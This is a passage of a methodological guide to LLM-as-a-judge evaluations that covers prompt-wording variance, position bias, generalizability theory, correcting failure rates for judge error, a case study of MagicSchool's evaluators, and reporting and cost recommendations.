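5. Send some identical prompts twice. Otherwise the judge's random changes will count as effects of wording. The repeats must also be new calls. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, first repeated the calls to a panel of judges, the service that relayed them returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of cases. The judges would have appeared perfectly consistent if Anand had not logged an identifier for each response.

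6. If the judge compares two answers, show each pair in both orders. In Anand's pairwise test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A team that always lists its own model first would report some of that advantage as progress.

7. Log refusals and unreadable replies separately for each configuration. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, about 9.7% of the verdicts from 14 judges were malformed or missing. Anand found that some reasoning models returned nothing because the token limit left room only for a score. If the software drops such cases or fills in a default label, the failure rate moves for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

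8. Label a subset of the replies by hand, because every configuration can agree and still be wrong. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated judges that reward length. Their combined score passed the usual tests of agreement with human raters, yet it rose by 0.23 points on a 0–5 scale, relative to the human score, for each standard deviation of extra length.

9. Fix the thresholds and the list of judges before seeing any verdicts. Five wordings on three judges make 15 configurations, and a team that chooses afterwards has 15 chances to find one that favours its own chatbot. The choice of judges alone can change a conclusion. With all nine of Anand's judges, a single judge could not reach the usual reliability threshold of 0.8 on any of four sets of test items. Without a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, it could on three.

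### Why more items cannot replace more wordings

If 20% of 400 replies are failures, the sampling error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. This covers only the variation from which requests happen to be in the test. Suppose the failure rate also varies across equally good wordings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error of a result from one wording is √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 points.

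The invented team could spend more money in two ways:

| Plan | Judge calls | Error from items | Error from wording | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one wording | 400 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 4,000 items, one wording | 4,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 items, five wordings, averaged | 2,000 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Judging ten times as many items reduces the error by less than half a point, because all 4,000 verdicts share the same wording. Using five wordings instead reduces it by 2.4 points with half as many calls.

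The choice of judge adds error in the same way. If strictness varies between judges with a standard deviation of 6 points, testing five wordings on one judge gives a total error of √(3² + 6²) = 6.7 points. Spreading the same wordings over three judges reduces it to √(3² + 6²/3) = 4.6 points.

The team has to estimate the 5-point figure from its own wordings, and a handful gives only a rough estimate. If five wordings show a standard deviation of 5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14. With ten wordings, the range narrows to about 3.4 to 9, which is a good reason to follow Kishore's advice and write more than five.

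### Variance components

*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Each share is a *variance component*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and language-model raters of a Chinese language exam. Kishore's example uses simulated ratings of 120 written requests, with four wordings, three judge models and five runs of each combination:

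| Component | Share of variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 67.5% | Some responses are better than others |
| Response × model | 9.5% | Models disagree about which responses are better |
| Runs and residual | 6.7% | Scores change when nothing else does |
| Model | 4.8% | Some models are stricter overall |
| Response × wording × model | 4.5% | A wording reorders responses, but differently for each model |
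| Wording | 3.3% | Some wordings are stricter overall |
| Response × wording | 3.2% | Wordings change which responses score higher |
| Wording × model | 0.5% | A wording makes some models stricter than others |

The rows with a multiplication sign are *interactions*. If a wording lowers every score by half a point, it adds to the wording component and leaves the order of the responses unchanged. If it lowers only the scores of informal requests, it changes the order and adds to the response × wording component.

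With V for a component and n for the number of wordings (w), models (m) or runs (r), the error that affects the order of the responses is

error = V(response × wording)/n_w + V(response × model)/n_m + V(response × wording × model)/(n_w n_m) + V(residual)/(n_w n_m n_r)

Reliability is V(response) / (V(response) + error). One call under one configuration gives 67.5 / (67.5 + 3.2 + 9.5 + 4.5 + 6.7), or 0.74. Repeated runs of one configuration, the conventional check, would not have revealed the problem because they typically agreed at 0.93 (Krippendorff's alpha). If the scores' level matters as well as their order, the three components for strictness also count as error, and reliability falls to 0.67.

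A team can use the formula to plan its calls. Five runs of one configuration raise reliability only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of the components for the simulation, so these figures illustrate the method but don't measure how real judges behave.

A team must also decide whether its results are meant to apply to all competent judges or only to the ones it tested. With four wordings and three judge models, reliability is 0.93 for the broad claim and 0.98 for the narrow one. The narrow claim is legitimate only if the same three models will always be used as judges.

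### Measured limits of a single judge

Anand estimated components from 350,000 real judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models under three prompt setups) from 0 to 5 on items from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand selected for its power to tell systems apart. The quantity of interest was the quality of a system, not of a single response. As the number of items grows, the reliability of one judge approaches

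V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

The second term is a judge's tendency to rate particular systems higher or lower than other judges do, and adding items does not reduce it. On MT-Bench the limit was 0.60 with all nine judges, so this tendency varied about two thirds as much as the systems did. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.80.

The scoring method mattered even more than the choice of judges. MT-Bench's own template, with its 1–10 scale and reference answers, cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. When judges compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer separately, the limit for one judge rose to 0.99, although that format introduced the position bias described above.

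Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, and all were smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark could reliably detect. That does not make them false, but a small lead that is real under one judge may not appear under another.

The same arithmetic applies to wording. If a wording favours one system over another, only adding more wordings will reduce the resulting error, however many items the test includes. Anand's main experiment held the rubric fixed, so it cannot be used to estimate this error.

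Judges can differ greatly in strictness with little effect on a ranking. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), the standard deviation between judges on MT-Bench was 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the target model, while the average scores of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models were within 0.14 points of one another. If a strict judge lowers all three scores equally, their order stays the same. *CyclicJudge* also measured how much scores varied when a target model answered the same request again. The variation was negligible for Gemini and Claude but not for Qwen and Llama, so some target models need to answer each request more than once.

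### A ranking that holds for only one judge

In the invented test, suppose two judges receive three of the wordings and produce these failure rates:

| | Judge 1: X | Judge 1: Y | Judge 2: X | Judge 2: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 20% | 26% | 18% | 22% |
| Wording B | 14% | 20% | 15% | 13% |
| Wording C | 25% | 31% | 24% | 20% |

With Judge 1, X's failure rate varies by 11 points across the wordings, but Y's is always 6 points higher. With Judge 2, Y fails more often than X under wording A but less often under B and C. A team that ran only Judge 1, or only wording A, would conclude that Y fails more often. Averaging all six results also gives Y the higher failure rate, by 2.7 points, and hides the reversal with Judge 2.

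All six comparisons of X with Y use the same 800 replies, 400 from each chatbot, so the choice of requests cannot explain why the gap moves, but random changes in the verdicts might. If repeating a prompt on Judge 2 typically moves the gap by one point, a swing from 4 points in favor of one chatbot to 4 points in favor of the other is almost certainly caused by the wording. The team should then read the replies on which Judge 2 changed its verdict and have people label them.

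### One statistical model for all the verdicts

A team need not compare the cells by eye. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, set out a framework that estimates the quality of the target models and the biases of the graders together. Extended to include wording, their approach would give this model for the invented test:

log-odds of a failure label = average + target + judge + wording + item + (target × judge) + (target × wording) + (target × judge × wording)

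The target term measures the difference between X and Y, while the judge and wording terms account for differences in strictness. The three products measure how much the comparison depends on the judge and the instruction. For scores on a scale such as 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues use an ordered version with estimated boundaries between neighbouring scores, similar to the thresholds in the graded response model.

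The framework is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each term. This is useful with only three judges, because a single estimate would look more certain than it is. The team can also group related graders, and can fit the models with a free package called HiBayes. The paper's examples all use simulated data and cover graders, target models, items and length, so the team would have to add the wording terms itself.

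Dubois and colleagues also describe how to fix a threshold in advance by setting a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of effects too small to matter. A common default is ±0.18 in log-odds. If the original failure rate is 20%, that range covers rates from about 17% to 23%, which may be too wide for a safety claim.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Stable verdicts do not show that 20% is the right figure. With hand labels, the team can estimate the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of good replies it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, then adjust the raw rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

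corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.70, or 14%. Of the 400 replies, 57 are real failures. The judge flags 46 of them and wrongly flags 34 of the 343 good replies, for a total of 80 flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that win rates in pairwise tests have the same bias.

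The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If people label 200 randomly chosen replies, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. Using the 200 labels alone would give a standard error of only 2.5 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. The judge becomes worth using when it is more accurate and scores many more replies. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.98 and 4,000 replies, the standard error would fall to about 1.3 points.

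In an unusually easy example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. The judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and reports an accuracy of 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off, because accuracy can't be negative. If the same judge reported 50%, an interval that narrow would take nearly 900 labels by their formula, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

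Some judges are too inaccurate for the formula to work well. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The formula's denominator is then about 0.21, so any error in the raw rate grows almost fivefold. AICET instead fitted a regression to five hand-labelled datasets, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for a majority vote of 14 judges. The labelling took about 200 hours.

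Sensitivity and specificity depend on the configuration, so each wording needs its own correction. The same set of labels can be used for every configuration because the labels describe the replies.

Error rates can also differ between kinds of item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a convenience sample of labelled items will give the wrong correction if the items that count most are also harder to judge. Error rates can differ between target models too. If the judge is equally accurate on models X and Y, the correction widens the gap between them without changing their order. But if the judge misses more of X's failures than Y's, X looks safer than it is, and applying the same correction to both models will not fix that.

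*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within authorised limits. It sensibly keeps the uncorrected estimate as a main result and reports the corrected one as a check, because the error rates come from a small pilot audit.

### The MagicSchool evaluators

MagicSchool, whose AI products millions of teachers use, learned how much trouble an untested judge can cause. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as factual error or flattery. The judges send suspected failures to analysts rather than blocking replies, and the analysts decide whether the product needs a change.

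The pass rate for factual accuracy once dropped from 97% to 11% because a vendor had upgraded the judge model, not because the products had got worse. Confirming this took the team considerable time. If the team had first tested the new version on a fixed set of labelled replies, they would have found the fault before it reached the dashboard.

False alarms were also common. Over six months the judges made 2.5 million checks and flagged 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. The second model can be wrong too, but when real failures are this rare, even a small false alarm rate makes most flags false.

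The team made three changes. It chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure, rewrote the rubrics to require clear and serious failures, and, for most judges, required several runs (at most five) to agree. Requiring agreement filters out false flags, but it also discards real failures. If the runs were independent and all five had to agree, a good reply with a 30% chance of being flagged on each run would reach the analysts only 0.2% of the time, but a real failure with an 80% chance would reach them only 33% of the time.

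On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 and the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 49%. The judges also flagged all 570 cases designed as unmistakable failures. The number of moderate failures they now miss is unknown. The new rubrics deliberately set a higher threshold for flagging, so the drop in flags does not mean that the judges have become less sensitive to wording.

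Rohlfs and colleagues chose their settings on the same 2,482 cases they used to measure the results, so the settings probably look better than they would on new cases. They also changed rubrics, models and the number of runs together, so we can't tell which change helped most. They considered testing every combination too expensive. A smaller crossed test, with two rubrics, two models and either one run or several, would have needed only eight configurations per judge and could have used a few hundred separate cases.

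### Google's guidance and reporting standards

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), an article in the trade publication IT Brief, describes a three-part audit for judges that Google recommended in October 2026. Google advises teams to repeat identical prompts and measure how much the scores vary, to compare the judge with human experts using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and to use at least two judge models. It also suggests giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy.

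The audit, as Lagonsin reports it, does not test rewording. Google treats large swings between repeats as a sign of an ambiguous rubric, but small swings do not rule out that wording affects the verdict. Google also proposes checking whether models agree, to notice deterioration without immediate human review. This would catch a fault in one judge, but not an error that both share.

Published papers often omit basic facts about how they ran their evaluations. Anand audited 628 papers and found that only 17% to 20% stated whether the evaluation ran more than once. Yang and colleagues recommend that every study keep the raw replies and report how many verdicts were readable and how it handled ties and unreadable replies. When a study compares two judges, it should use only the items on which both gave a readable verdict. Kishore's checklist adds the full text of every wording, the evidence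 that the wordings are equivalent, and the exact version and access date of each model.

### Cost and a minimum report

The invented team would need 12,000 calls to test two chatbots on 400 requests with five wordings and three judges. Repeating every configuration on 100 of the requests adds 3,000 calls. *Judging the Judges* gives costs of about $0.001 per judgement for a mid-priced model and $0.015 for a leading one, so the whole test would cost between $15 and $225. Judging long documents costs more. In *Magis-Bench*, using one judge to grade a model's answers to 74 legal questions cost $4.43 to $5.91, or 6 to 8 cents per answer. At that price, the same test would cost $900 to $1,200. Hand labels may well cost more than the calls.

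A team with little money should run a smaller crossed design rather than abandon it. With 100 requests, three wordings, two judges from different families and one repeated wording per judge, the test takes 1,600 calls for the two chatbots combined. Those calls cost $24 at the higher of the two prices in *Judging the Judges*.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests hand-labeling 30 to 50 examples. That is enough to reject a poor judge but too few to confirm that a judge is good, because one that matches 36 of 40 labels could plausibly have a true agreement rate anywhere from 77% to 96%.

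Fifty labels give a more precise estimate of the failure rate if the team splits them between replies the judge flagged and replies it passed. Suppose one configuration flags 40 of the 200 replies, and people label 25 from each group. If 14 of the flagged replies and one of the passed replies are real failures, the estimated failure rate is (40 × 14/25 + 160 × 1/25) / 200, or about 14%. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 5 if the 50 replies were chosen at random from all 200.

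The minimum report then contains:

- the conclusion under test, the thresholds and the date when the team fixed them
- every wording in full, and who confirmed that they ask for the same decision
- the version of each judge, the dates of the calls, the decoding settings and the parser's rule for unreadable replies
- each chatbot's failure rate under each of the six configurations, not only the average
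- repeat agreement for each judge, and how many verdicts changed in each direction between wordings
- the number of refusals and unreadable replies in each configuration
- the counts behind the hand labels, with flagged and passed replies listed separately
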